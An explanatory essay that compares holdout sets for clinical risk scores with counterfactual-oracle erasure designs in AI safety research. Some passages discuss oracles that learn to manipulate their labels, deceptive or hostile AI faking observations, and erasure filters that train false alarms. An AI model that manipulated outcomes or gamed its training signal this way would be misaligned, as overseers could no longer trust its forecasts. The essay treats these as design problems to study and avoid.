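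The worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks too, so doctors don't give it to every pregnant woman. A score called ASPRE helps them choose who gets it. In the example, a hypothetical region has 80,000 pregnancies a year and analysts refit the score every five years, so N is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem at highest risk. If they have no score, they pick those women using existing guidelines. The aim is to minimize the number of cases of pre-eclampsia.

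If k₂ follows a power law, the best size for the holdout set is about 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total. A more flexible method gives 13,313, or 3.3%, with a plausible range of 9,210 to 17,619.

The difference hardly matters. *ASPRE example* works through the calculation with code and gives the fitted curve, which can be used to calculate the expected number of cases for other sizes.

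| Women held out | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,404 |
| 10,271 | 8,172 |
| 13,313 | 8,174 |
| 30,000 | 8,213 |
| All 400,000 (no score in use) | 9,415 |

Holding out three times the best number of women adds about 40 cases, while holding out a tenth of the best number adds more than 230. This fits Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' advice to err toward a larger holdout set.

On the same curve, the held-out women have a 2.35% chance of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.03% for women whose doctors have the refitted score. That difference makes about 33 extra cases among the 10,271 women held out, or one for every 310. Even with the holdout, using the score prevents about 1,240 cases.

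These numbers are illustrative because the original ASPRE data were not available and the curve comes from simulated patients. The risk without a score is also uncertain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give it as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another. The code uses 2.35%. With 2.2%, the best size would be about 14,400.

Pre-eclampsia also suits a holdout unusually well because doctors know the outcome within months. For QRISK3, analysts would have to withhold scores from the holdout patients for ten years to directly measure risk when no score is used, and the refitted score would reflect medical practice from a decade earlier.

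### The same sum in both designs

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the oracle design as ordinary supervised learning, in which a predictor trains on examples that come with the right answer. In this account, an erasure means that the current question is randomly selected as a training example. The oracle keeps learning while it is in use, so it can adjust when the world changes, although it may perform badly while adjusting.

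Wei Dai stresses that the oracle must have no influence on the label. People who help produce the label may see the question but not the oracle's answer. In a clinic, this would mean the doctors of held-out patients can see the medical record but not the score.

He takes the idea of random selection from *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the reference website Arbital. Developers usually collect data, train a system and then deploy it. The system can fail later because conditions have changed or because it has picked up accidental patterns in the old data. Christiano proposes letting any case in actual use become a training case, and choosing which ones only after the system has responded. If the system can't predict the choice, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest. Labelling a small fraction of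 cases is enough. Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill for most present purposes, and values it mainly as a check that a robust solution exists.

Christiano's guarantee covers the questions and the system's answers to them, but not what happens after people read the answers. In the toy market, the trained oracle forecasts 6 for company 20 whether or not an erasure follows, as his argument implies. The forecast is still 1.8 too low once it is public.

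Neither Wei Dai nor Christiano discusses medicine here, so the next step is an inference. Let H be 1 for a held-out patient and 0 for everyone else, and let ρ(X) be the score for a patient with characteristics X. Fitting the score to the holdout set by least squares means choosing ρ to minimize

E[H × (Y − ρ(X))²]

This is the oracle's expected reward with the sign reversed, where H replaces I_E, the patient's outcome Y replaces F, and the score replaces o. The solution also has the same form. The best score for a patient with characteristics x is E[Y | X = x, H = 1], the average outcome among held-out patients with those characteristics. The two designs are therefore the same statistical procedure, though AI researchers describe it in terms of incentives and statisticians in terms of data.

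Random selection serves the same purpose in holdout sets and erasure events. It provides exchangeability by ensuring that held-out cases don't differ systematically from the others, and positivity by giving every kind of case included in the selection some chance of going uninfluenced. It can't guarantee consistency, because someone still has to define "without a prediction." It also can't rule out interference, because other patients' scores may still affect a patient who has no score.

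In practice, the designs differ in several ways.

| | Erasure event | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| When chance decides | After the oracle has answered | Before anyone computes a score |
| What one draw withholds | An answer from all its readers | One patient's score |
| When the predictor learns | After each erasure | At the end of each period |
| Share withheld | "Small", with no set figure | Calculated from costs (2.6% for pre-eclampsia) |

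The timing of the holdout draw matters most. A formula such as QRISK3 gives the same score for the same patient data whether or not the patient is in the holdout set, so analysts can safely draw the sample in advance. A capable oracle might answer differently if it could detect which answers people would read.

Wei Dai became less confident about this part of the design. He had written that self-confirming predictions can't happen if a secure automatic system does the scoring and the labels are independent. After objections in the comments, he accepted that training might produce an oracle that tries to change the label instead of predicting it. Analysts don't have to worry about this with a risk formula.

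### Who goes without

In the pre-eclampsia example, the 33 extra cases occur among women in the holdout set, while the other 389,729 women benefit from an accurate score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, ask when this is defensible. Two of them, Aslett and Liley, also worked on the holdout theory, but they don't treat the answer as obvious.

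They argue for holdout sets by comparing them with the alternatives. Doctors have a duty to each patient to use any score that helps. If every doctor does so, the next refit can only be naive, and the patients who get misleadingly low scores haven't consented to that either. Keeping the old score doesn't avoid the problem, since it becomes less accurate as medicine and the population change. Held-out patients can still have any treatment that they and their doctors agree on.

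Clinical trials are a weaker precedent for holdout sets. Doctors normally justify randomizing patients by *equipoise*, meaning that experts don't know which option is better. But a clinic that uses a risk score presumably believes the score helps, and if it didn't help, there would be no reason to update it. Chislett and colleagues accept that equipoise is missing and reply that a trial compares a new treatment with a stable standard of care, whereas the benefit of a score fades unless someone updates the score. That is a good reason to want the data, but the held-out patients still knowingly receive worse care, so the case for a holdout has to rest on the loss being small.

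Asking patients for consent would help, but it could bias the holdout set. People who volunteer to go without a score are unlikely to be typical patients, and a score fitted to them may be wrong for everyone else. Groups that volunteer more often would also bear more of the harm. A random sample avoids both problems only if nobody can decline. Chislett and colleagues note that British law doesn't necessarily require consent for using health records to train a model, but they warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system. Withholding a useful score goes further than using someone's records, and a patient who doesn't know about the holdout may reasonably assume that their doctor has the score.

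A compromise is to randomize whole hospitals or districts, so that each doctor can treat all patients alike and use all the available information. But care then depends on where people live, and a handful of districts may not represent the country.

The harm a patient risks when a score is withheld varies greatly from one score to another. Chislett and colleagues contrast SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. A family doctor considers it alongside many other things, and any harm from not having it is likely to be slight and slow to appear. They think a holdout could be justified for SPARRA. The Epic Sepsis Model re-estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may need to act at once. Withholding those alerts would, in their view, be a gross violation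 of research ethics, even with consent.

They also observe that when withholding a score is dangerous, errors in the score are usually dangerous too. Holdouts are thus easiest to defend where an accurate score matters least. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly note that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to lack a score, k₁ in their formula is infinite, no holdout is possible, and everyone gets a less accurate score. They suggest tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as better candidates for holdouts.

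Even the latest version of SPARRA, version 4, was developed without a holdout set. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on records from 2013 to 2018, when family doctors could already see version 3 scores. The developers feared that version 4 would underestimate some people's risk, so they proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This made the predictions slightly less accurate overall.

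Showing doctors the higher of the old and refitted scores is a sensible stopgap. If a patient's no-score risk is 50%, and a naive refit lowers the score to 30%, doctors still see 50%. But this method doesn't distinguish a risk that treatment has hidden from one that has really fallen. Doctors would also see 50% if better medicine had cut the no-score risk to 20%, or if the no-score risk had risen to 60% while treatment kept the observed rate at 35%.

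Suppose an oracle correctly gives a dam an 80% chance of failing unless someone repairs it. If an erasure hides that forecast, the engineers may do nothing, leaving the people who live below the dam at risk for the sake of the oracle's training. The operators can't ask another oracle for the warning, because its forecast would influence the outcome they need for training. They could exempt urgent questions from erasure, but then the oracle would get no training on them.

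The holdout formula could in principle also be used to set the erasure rate, with questions replacing patients, if someone could estimate the loss from each missing answer. The total loss would be fairly predictable for thousands of routine questions with similar stakes, as it is for the pregnant women, but not for a few very important questions. At the pre-eclampsia rate of 2.6%, an oracle's operators would lose about one answer in 39, chosen at random.

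## Which world the held-out cases represent

Choosing the held-out cases at random makes them resemble the rest, but it doesn't determine what happens to them afterwards. Doctors still treat a patient whose score is missing, and people who can't read one oracle's answer may read another's. "What would happen without the prediction" can therefore refer to several worlds, and a holdout or an erasure shows only one of them.

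### Four answers to one patient's question

Clinical trials raise a similar question when patients start an extra treatment partway through. A European Medicines Agency guideline sets out five ways to handle this, and *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) adapts four of them to risk prediction. In the paper's setup, nobody is on the treatment at the start. T is the time until the outcome, V is the time until treatment starts, and t is the end of the prediction period. Each probability in the table is for patients with the same starting characteristics, X(0).

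| Strategy | What it estimates | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Risk of the outcome, whether or not treatment starts | P(T ≤ t) |
| Composite | Risk of the outcome or treatment, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ t) |
| While untreated | Risk of the outcome before any treatment | P(T ≤ t, T < V) |
| Hypothetical | Risk of the outcome if treatment never started | P(T^(v=∞) ≤ t) |

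The hypothetical strategy gives untreated risk. Its formula in full is

P(T^(v=∞) ≤ t | X(0))

The superscript sets V to infinity, so T^(v=∞) is the time at which the patient would have the outcome if treatment never came.

The four numbers can be far apart. Van Geloven and colleagues calculate them for 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis, with death as the outcome and a kidney transplant as the treatment. For a 50-year-old who starts on hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, the chance of dying within ten years while still waiting for a transplant is about 34%. Including deaths after a transplant raises it to 43%. The chance of either dying or getting a transplant is 95%, which leaves 5% alive and still on dialysis. If nobody received transplants, between 59% and 62% would die, depending on the estimation method.

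A patient might want any of these numbers, but van Geloven and colleagues accept only the hypothetical one for deciding whether to start the treatment. The other three depend on past treatment decisions, so they become inaccurate as soon as doctors treat new patients more or less often than before. Developers don't always say which number they are estimating. For five of 16 models that predict death on dialysis, they did not say how they had handled transplants. For another five, they stopped following patients at the transplant, which amounts to the hypothetical strategy, but did not explain what this meant for the risks they reported.

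### Usual care includes treatment

Consider again the patients whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose that doctors who have no score still recognize some of these patients as high-risk and treat 20% of them. The no-score risk is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A holdout set estimates this 42%, no matter how large it is or how carefully analysts draw it. In van Geloven and colleagues' terms, this is the risk under the ignore-treatment strategy in a clinic without a score. If treatment starts immediately, the same patients have a while-untreated risk of 40% and a composite risk of 60%, while their untreated risk is still 50%.

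Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues chose no-score risk deliberately. They picture a doctor who responds to a high score by doing something in addition to standard practice. For a new prevention programme added to usual care, 42% is the right starting point. It is the wrong one for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug that usual care already includes. The drug would cut this patient's risk by 40 percentage points, but comparing 42% with 10% suggests a cut of only 32 points.

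The error is largest where usual care works best. If doctors without a score already treated 90% of these patients, the no-score risk would be 14%. A doctor who mistook that for the untreated risk might decide the patient didn't need the drug, and the patient's risk would then be 50%.

Even data from before a score existed can have this problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that some women in the original data for ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score, may have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried about them. They assume the effect is small and mention van Geloven and colleagues' methods as a way to correct for it.

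Analysts who know which held-out patients received treatment can try to recover the untreated risk of 50% from the observed 42%. In this example they could look at the untreated 80%, because the patients are all alike. Real doctors have reasons for treating one patient and not another, so analysts who want the untreated risk still have to account for those choices, even with a random holdout. They also need to decide which treatments to remove. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest handling most treatments as background care and using the hypothetical strategy only for the treatment the doctor is deciding on. A score for prescribing statins would then estimate people's risk if they took no statins but still took their blood-pressure drugs.

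### Four silent worlds for an oracle

Erasing a forecast leaves the same gap, because people can still act on the danger without seeing the forecast. The dam described earlier has an 80% chance of failing if nobody repairs it. Suppose that routine inspections lead to a repair one time in four, and that a repaired dam is safe. The chance of failure without a forecast is then 60%. An oracle that learns from erased forecasts about such dams will answer 60%, but engineers deciding whether to repair one need to know the 80%.

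*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with a *twin network*, a diagram containing two versions of the world. People read the answer in one version and not in the other, and only the second version affects the oracle's reward. The diagram removes a single link, the one from this answer to its readers. Designers who want a forecast of a world "without influence" might have any of four worlds in mind:

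- *This answer unread*: nobody reads this oracle's answer, but other predictors carry on as usual.
- *All answers unread*: other predictors exist, but nobody reads what any of them forecast about this question.
- *No predictors in existence*: people have never had such systems to rely on.
- *Question never asked*: nobody put the question to an oracle in the first place.

The last of these differs from an unread answer because the question itself can have effects. Wei Dai's version of the design lets people see the question, and engineers who hear that someone has asked about their dam may inspect it.

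Some invented figures show how much the chance of a repair to the dam can differ between these worlds. Suppose the question alone raises that chance from 25% to 40%. In a world that never had oracles, the dam's owners employ more inspectors, and the chance is 50%. Finally, suppose a second oracle publishes a warning nine times in ten, and the engineers always respond with a repair.

| World | Chance of repair | Chance of failure |
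|---|---|---|
| Nobody repairs the dam | 0% | 80% |
| Question never asked | 25% | 60% |
| Question asked, all answers unread | 40% | 48% |
| No predictors in existence | 50% | 40% |
| This answer unread, second oracle active | 94% | 4.8% |

An ordinary erasure samples the world in the last row. The first oracle could report that the dam is almost certainly safe, exactly as its training rewards, but this would be true only because the engineers usually get a warning from another oracle.

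Some researchers do not want a forecast of a world where the answer goes unread. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that anyone who has read the answer is no longer in that world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that may forecast the effects of its own published answers, provided that its training never rewards it for those effects. Whether a world with an unread answer is worth asking about is a separate question from which such world an erasure reveals.

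### Two oracles and two lotteries

Armstrong and O'Rourke have a rule against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the second oracle's answer could influence the outcome the first is predicting. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two oracles' erasure events. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if neither oracle has any influence. But the first oracle is rewarded whenever E₁ happens, whether or not E₂ does, so its best answer is E(F | E₁).

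In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, company 20 makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if people do read one. Suppose the operators break the rule, and each oracle's answer has a one-in-ten chance of erasure. The second oracle comes into play only after the first answer has disappeared, so it correctly learns to answer 6. Nine times in ten people read that answer, and the company makes 7.8. The first oracle therefore learns

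E(F | E₁) = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.62

Its forecast is 1.62 too high for the world that the operators had in mind.

The operators can avoid asking a second oracle, but they can't stop a rival firm from using its own. Extending the example to two firms shows what could happen. Both oracles forecast company 20's profit at the same time, each with its own one-in-ten lottery, and the market responds to the average of whatever forecasts it can read. When the first answer disappears, the second is still public nine times in ten. If the second oracle's forecast is o₂, the first oracle learns

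o₁ = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6 × o₂) = 4.38 + 0.54 × o₂

The second oracle learns from the first in the same way. If both begin at 6, their next forecasts are 7.62, then 8.49, then 8.97, and they settle at about 9.52, much closer to the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 than to the 6 that both firms wanted. Rarer erasures move the forecasts even further from 6, because the other oracle's forecast is then almost always public. With a one-in-a-hundred lottery, they settle at about 10.4.

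Neither firm would notice anything wrong, because each oracle trains only on its own unread answers, as the design requires, and those answers are right on average. Neither oracle is trained to influence anyone. Each one's predictions include the effects of the other's influence, much as QRISK3's predictions include the effects of the statins that doctors prescribed during follow-up.

A single lottery for both oracles would solve the problem in this market. The two answers would always disappear together, so both oracles would learn to answer 6.

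### Asking for a world without predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to choose the world. It considers a large language model that has learned to predict text from all over the world and is steered by *conditioning*, which means giving the model some observations and asking what else people would observe if those were real. A user describes a silent world and asks for a forecast from inside it, instead of creating one with a lottery.

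The user might describe a world in which people ignore everything that predictive models tell them. People don't usually ignore powerful forecasting tools, so Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model might treat this as evidence that a deceptive AI has taken over, and then predict what that AI would write. They prefer a description in which people promise beforehand to ignore the answer if a truly random number comes up a certain way, because such a promise is believable and a deceptive AI can't control the number.

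A user can only supply observations, and no observation proves that a number was random. The model may still assign some probability to someone having tampered with the random number generator. The people in the predicted world might also take a very lucky draw as evidence that they live in a simulation, and behave differently.

Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious problem. Even if nobody reads a model's answer, a second system may be able to infer it and base its own public forecast on it. The hidden answer then affects the outcome, which undermines the step in the counterfactual oracle's derivation that makes F independent of an unread answer. Two models with similar training might also give similar answers, so a model could use its own answer to predict what the others will publish. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no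 powerful AI systems, because ignoring one model isn't enough.

Such a world is hard to ask for. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing events that would hold back AI development, such as a disaster that destroys computer-chip factories, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. But they also argue that the more unlikely the described events are, the more plausible it becomes that someone has faked the observations. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a hostile AI that already exists and would fake whatever observations the user supplies. If the described events otherwise have a chance of one in 100,000, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the AI faked them. Once the described events are less likely than such an AI, a more elaborate description makes the forecast less trustworthy.

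A real lottery has an advantage because the oracle learns from cases where its prediction was actually withheld and doesn't have to explain a strange scenario. But no lottery can produce a world in which AI was never invented, so designers who want predictions about that world can rely only on the model's extrapolation.

### Doctors who remember the score

One patient's score can affect another patient's care too. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) study clinics that adjust a risk model, or the threshold for acting on it, as results come in from earlier patients. In one of their simulations, a heart-disease prevention programme has room for 30% of patients. The clinic starts by referring everyone whose risk exceeds 10%, then raises the threshold to about 18% to keep referrals within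 capacity. A patient with a 15% risk is referred early on but not later, because of the patients who came in between.

They can correct for this because they know how the clinic sets each score and threshold. For every patient, they calculate the scores that earlier versions of the system would have given, then compare patients whose full sets of scores are similar. In the simulation, they estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. The method allows earlier patients to affect a later patient's score and treatment, but it assumes that once a patient's treatment is fixed, nobody else's treatment affects that patient's outcome.

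A doctor who has used a risk score for several years learns which combinations of age, blood pressure and family history make it high. When a held-out patient has one of those combinations, the doctor can tell that the score would be high without seeing it. This is an inference about how doctors are likely to behave, not a measured effect, and nobody has a formula for what they remember.

In the 50%/10% example, doctors who had never used a score treated 20% of patients. If experience with the score leads them to treat 40% of held-out patients, the holdout gives

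0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

This is lower than the 42% that analysts would have found before doctors started using the score. Refitting the score to these patients would bring back some of the bias that the holdout was supposed to prevent. The rate could also be higher than 42%, because doctors who have come to depend on the score might get worse at spotting high-risk patients without it. If they treated only 10% of these patients, the holdout would give 46%.

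Whether 34% is a mistake depends on the estimand. It correctly describes what would happen if the clinic switched off the score tomorrow, since the doctors would keep what they had learned, but not what would happen in a clinic that never had the score. Oracle designers face the same choice between predicting what happens if one answer goes unread and predicting a world without predictors, because people remember an oracle's earlier answers. For example, a forecast that people read in March can still affect a company's profit after an erasure hides the April forecast.

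### What it costs to keep the influence out

One remedy is *cluster randomization*, which randomly selects whole medical practices instead of individual patients. Doctors in the selected practices don't use the score for anyone, so they have fewer chances to learn how it tends to rate patients. The same practices would have to go without the score permanently, because if practices took turns, each would enter the holdout with doctors who had just spent years using it. That would worsen the drawback Chislett and colleagues saw in such schemes, that care depends on where people live.

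The holdout would also have to be bigger. Patients at one practice tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient provides less new information. For estimating an average risk, the standard correction multiplies the required number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients per practice and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients at the same practice. With 500 patients per practice and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6. In the pre-eclampsia example, it would take some 61,500 women to match the precision of 10,271 women drawn individually. Those women would all go without the score, so a clinic would want good evidence that its doctors' memories were really distorting the results.

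*Blinding* keeps people from knowing which group a patient is in. Drug trials do this with a placebo pill. A risk score has no harmless equivalent, because a doctor who saw a made-up score might act on it. Blinding is easier with a system that only alerts doctors to high-risk patients, since neither held-out patients nor low-risk patients trigger an alert. But the doctor will take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is at low risk. If this false reassurance reduces treatment from 20% to 5%, the held-out risk is 48%. That is a better estimate of untreated risk, but the clinic would get it by misleading doctors into leaving sick people untreated.

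The shared lottery for oracles has a different drawback, since readers lose every forecast at once. Two independent one-in-ten lotteries remove both answers only one time in a hundred, whereas a shared one-in-ten lottery removes both one time in ten. The firms could cut the shared rate to one in a hundred, but each oracle would then get a tenth as many training cases.

Every firm would also have to take part. If a third oracle in the toy market stays outside the agreement and always publishes the self-consistent forecast of 10.5, the company makes 10.5 even when the other two are silent. Both will then learn to answer 10.5. The firms would also need to agree on which questions count as the same, since a forecast of a company's share price can influence its profit. And the silence would have to last until the outcome is known. Firms might tolerate this for a question about the next three months,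 but few would accept ten years of silence about a question that a competitor might answer at any time.

### When people notice the silence

Even complete silence can affect the outcome if people know about it. Van Geloven and colleagues mention a similar problem with untreated risk. Their hypothetical strategy assumes that patients would behave the same way in a world without the treatment. If people took better care of themselves because they knew no treatment was available, the estimate would be wrong. Van Geloven and colleagues don't think this usually rules out the approach. That seems reasonable for statins, since most people probably don't plan their diets around whether they could be prescribed one later.

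People who depend on an oracle might react more strongly to a missing answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers warn of some danger, and random erasure hides 2% of all answers. Readers then find 20 blanks, 4 of which conceal warnings. Warnings make up 20% of the blanks, the same share as among all answers, so readers can't infer anything about the danger from a blank.

This changes if the operators also withhold answers for other reasons. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a guardrail replaces an answer with a "no prediction" symbol when releasing it looks more harmful than withholding it by too wide a margin. If a system has both random erasures and such a guardrail, and the guardrail stops a tenth of the remaining warnings, that adds about 20 blanks, all of which conceal warnings. Now 24 of the 40 blanks conceal warnings, and a reader who finds a blank should raise their estimate of the chance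 of danger from 20% to 60%. The oracle would then learn about a world in which people had received a vague warning. Operators could avoid this by labelling the random erasures, as long as readers believed the labels.

A labelled random erasure can still change what people do, because people who rely on a prediction may react to its unexpected absence in ways they wouldn't if they had never had it. Investors may postpone a decision or pay for advice they wouldn't otherwise have sought. A doctor who notices that a score is missing may examine the patient more carefully. If this raised the treatment rate from 20% to 35% in the 50%/10% example, the held-out risk would be 36% instead of 42%.

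*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a counterfactual oracle whose erasure events happen only in the *planning world*, the model of the world that the system uses to work out its answers. Users receive every answer, so nobody misses a warning or reacts to a missing answer. But the forecast is then only as good as the model's prediction of what would happen if an answer were erased, and there are no real erasures to check that prediction against. Medical statisticians make a similar trade-off when they estimate untreated risk from the records of a clinic that treats people. No patient has to go without treatment for the sake of the data, but the estimate rests on assumptions that, as van Geloven and colleagues point out, nobody can test.

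## Positivity: the uninfluenced case has to occur

Analysts can learn a patient's untreated risk from medical records only if some similar patients went untreated. Let A be 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. Positivity requires that

P(A = 0 | X = x) > 0

for every set of characteristics x that the analysts want to make predictions about. To state the condition for a holdout set, replace "untreated" with "without a score". For an oracle, replace it with "unread".

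In a *structural* violation of positivity, something rules out the untreated case. If doctors always follow a guideline to give a drug to everyone whose blood pressure is above 150, no amount of data will include an untreated patient with a pressure of 180. In a *chance* violation, doctors leave some of these patients untreated, but few or none happen to be in the records, so more data would fix the problem.

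### What a model does about the gap

*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of structural violations of positivity. In the first, a hospital that never treats tumours of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, builds a model that uses tumour location as a predictor. The model can't make a prediction for a patient with an oropharyngeal tumour. In the second, developers use data only from adults to fit a model that includes age as a predictor. The model may still produce a risk for a 16-year-old by continuing the pattern found in adults. That risk may be right, but users can't tell from the output that it is a guess.

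Such a guess can be far off. Suppose doctors give a drug to every man with a blood pressure above 150, so analysts have untreated outcomes only for men below that. A straight line might fit those outcomes about as well as a curve in which risk doubles with every 20 points of pressure.

| Blood pressure | Straight line | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4% | 4% |
| 130 | 6% | 5.7% |
| 140 | 8% | 8% |
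| 180 (always treated) | 16% | 32% |

Among 1,000 untreated men with a pressure of 130, the straight line predicts 60 cases and the doubling curve predicts 57. Chance alone easily moves the count by 7 or 8, so we can't use it to determine which curve is right. At 180 the predictions differ by a factor of two, but we will never observe an untreated man at that pressure, so we can't check them.

Outcomes among the treated men can help if we know roughly how much the drug reduces risk. Suppose 12% of the treated men at 180 fall ill. If the drug cuts risk by a quarter, their untreated risk is 16%, as the straight line predicts. If it halves the risk, their untreated risk is 24%, and both curves are wrong. Xu and colleagues did this for statins, using the effect measured in trials. The estimate then depends on the drug working as well in these men as it did in the trial, rather than on the shape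 of a curve.

Older records can also supply the missing cases. Meijerink and colleagues show this with synthetic data in a simplified Dutch example about proton therapy for head and neck cancer. Proton therapy is more precise and more expensive than standard photon radiotherapy. In 2018 and 2019, patients received it only if a formula predicted that it would lower their risk of swallowing problems by more than 10 percentage points. Patients with the same values in the formula always got the same treatment, so none of the photon patients from those years were comparable to the proton patients. The analysts therefore fit a model to 750 patients from 2007 to 2017, when everyone received photons, and apply it to the 93 who received protons. The model predicts that 47% of these 93 patients would have had swallowing problems with photons, compared with the 25% who had them with protons.

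This works only if photon therapy would have given the same results in 2018 as in earlier years for patients with the same recorded characteristics. If doctors had learned to spare organs that the model leaves out, the 47% would be too high. As a check, the analysts apply the model to the 207 patients who still received photons in 2018 and 2019, and on average the predictions match the outcomes (difference 0 points, 95% confidence interval −5 to 5). But the formula did not select these patients, and Meijerink and colleagues warn that good agreement in this group does not guarantee good predictions for the proton patients, whose outcomes under photons nobody can observe.

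Another option is to ask a question that the data can answer. Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, predicts outcomes under *incremental interventions*, which make treatment more or less likely without requiring or forbidding it. If a patient's chance of treatment is π, the intervention multiplies the odds by a factor δ, and the new chance is

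δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

Setting δ to 0 gives the untreated risk, but Kim's method then requires every patient's chance of going untreated to stay above some fixed minimum. Suppose doctors treat 99% of patients of a certain kind. To estimate their untreated risk, each untreated patient has to represent 100 patients, so the result depends on a few people. With δ at 0.1, the weight on each untreated patient falls to about 9 and the estimate is much steadier, but 91% of the patients are still treated in this scenario. If their risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, as in the earlier example, the estimate is 13.7%, which is little help to a doctor who needs to know the 50%. If doctors treat everyone of that kind, π is 1 and stays at 1 for any δ above 0.

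### Counting erased answers

An oracle's operators run the lottery themselves, so they can satisfy positivity on paper by giving every answer the same chance of erasure, e. They may still get too few erased answers of the kind they care about. If people ask N questions and a share q of them are of that kind, the expected number of erased cases is

N × e × q

With 10,000 questions and an erasure rate of 1%, a kind of question that makes up 0.5% of the total occurs 50 times, and the lottery erases 0.5 of those cases on average. The chance that it erases none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance of at least one erased case, the operators would need about 60,000 questions or an erasure rate of 5.8%. One case is not enough to estimate a probability. With 100 erased cases, they could estimate a probability near 50% to within about 10 points either way, but at the original rates they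 would need 2 million questions to get that many.

Risk in rare groups is hard to estimate from a holdout set too. If a group makes up 0.5% of pregnancies, about 51 of the 10,271 women held out in the pre-eclampsia example belong to it, and only about one of them would develop the condition. Analysts therefore assume that risk factors have much the same effect across groups, so that data from the other 10,220 women can contribute to the estimate. An oracle can also learn about rare questions from common ones, if people react to the answers in similar ways.

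Operators might prefer to erase different kinds of answer at different rates, such as 10% for routine questions and 1% for grave ones. The erased answers would then contain too many routine questions. The standard correction gives each erased case a weight of 1/e, so that a routine case counts 10 times and a grave one 100 times. This is right on average. A loss of L enters the total as L/e with probability e and as 0 otherwise, which gives an expected value of L. The variance, however, is

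L² × (1/e − 1)

For a loss of 1, this is 9 at an erasure rate of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. A single grave case with a weight of 100 can pull training far in one direction. If the lottery has not erased any grave answers, there are no grave cases to weight.

### Setting the rate before the answer arrives

The erasure rate can depend on the question but not on the answer, because Armstrong and O'Rourke's derivation requires P(E) to be the same for every answer. Suppose an automatic filter lowers the erasure rate from 10% to 1% whenever the forecast chance of a disaster is 50% or more. A dam has a 40% chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast.

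| Forecast | Expected squared error if erased | Chance of erasure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | 0.24 | 10% | 0.024 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.0025 |

The exaggerated forecast has about a tenth of the correct forecast's expected loss, so this arrangement trains the oracle to raise false alarms. Weighting each erased case by 1/e would restore the losses to 0.24 for the correct forecast and 0.25 for the exaggerated one, so the correct one would score best again. But if the filter never erases warnings, every warning has an expected loss of zero, and no weight can change that. People also can't replace the filter by reading the answer and then deciding whether to erase it, because the method requires that nobody has read the answer in an erased case.

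### Decision markets and the need to gamble

Research on *decision markets* has arrived at the same requirement. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each action a decision maker could take, and earn money for improving on the current forecast. The decision maker then picks one action and sees only its result, so she can't score the forecasts about the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire one of two software developers. The market puts the chance of finishing a project on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can make money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. An honest report leads the manager to hire B and earns nothing, so the expert does better by claiming that B has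 almost no chance of finishing on time.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty the single best policy for every expert if and only if the decision maker gives every action some chance. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that has no chance. Any given report earns them both the same expected payment, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own view. If every action has a chance, dividing each payment by the probability of the action taken (the 1/e weight again) is enough. The decision maker's worst possible loss then grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a budget sets a minimum probability. If an unweighted payment can reach $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, every action needs a chance of at least 2%.

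For an oracle, the two actions would be publishing the answer and erasing it. This comparison is an inference, since Chen and colleagues do not discuss oracles. The oracle has to forecast only what happens after an erasure, so only erasure must always have some chance of happening.

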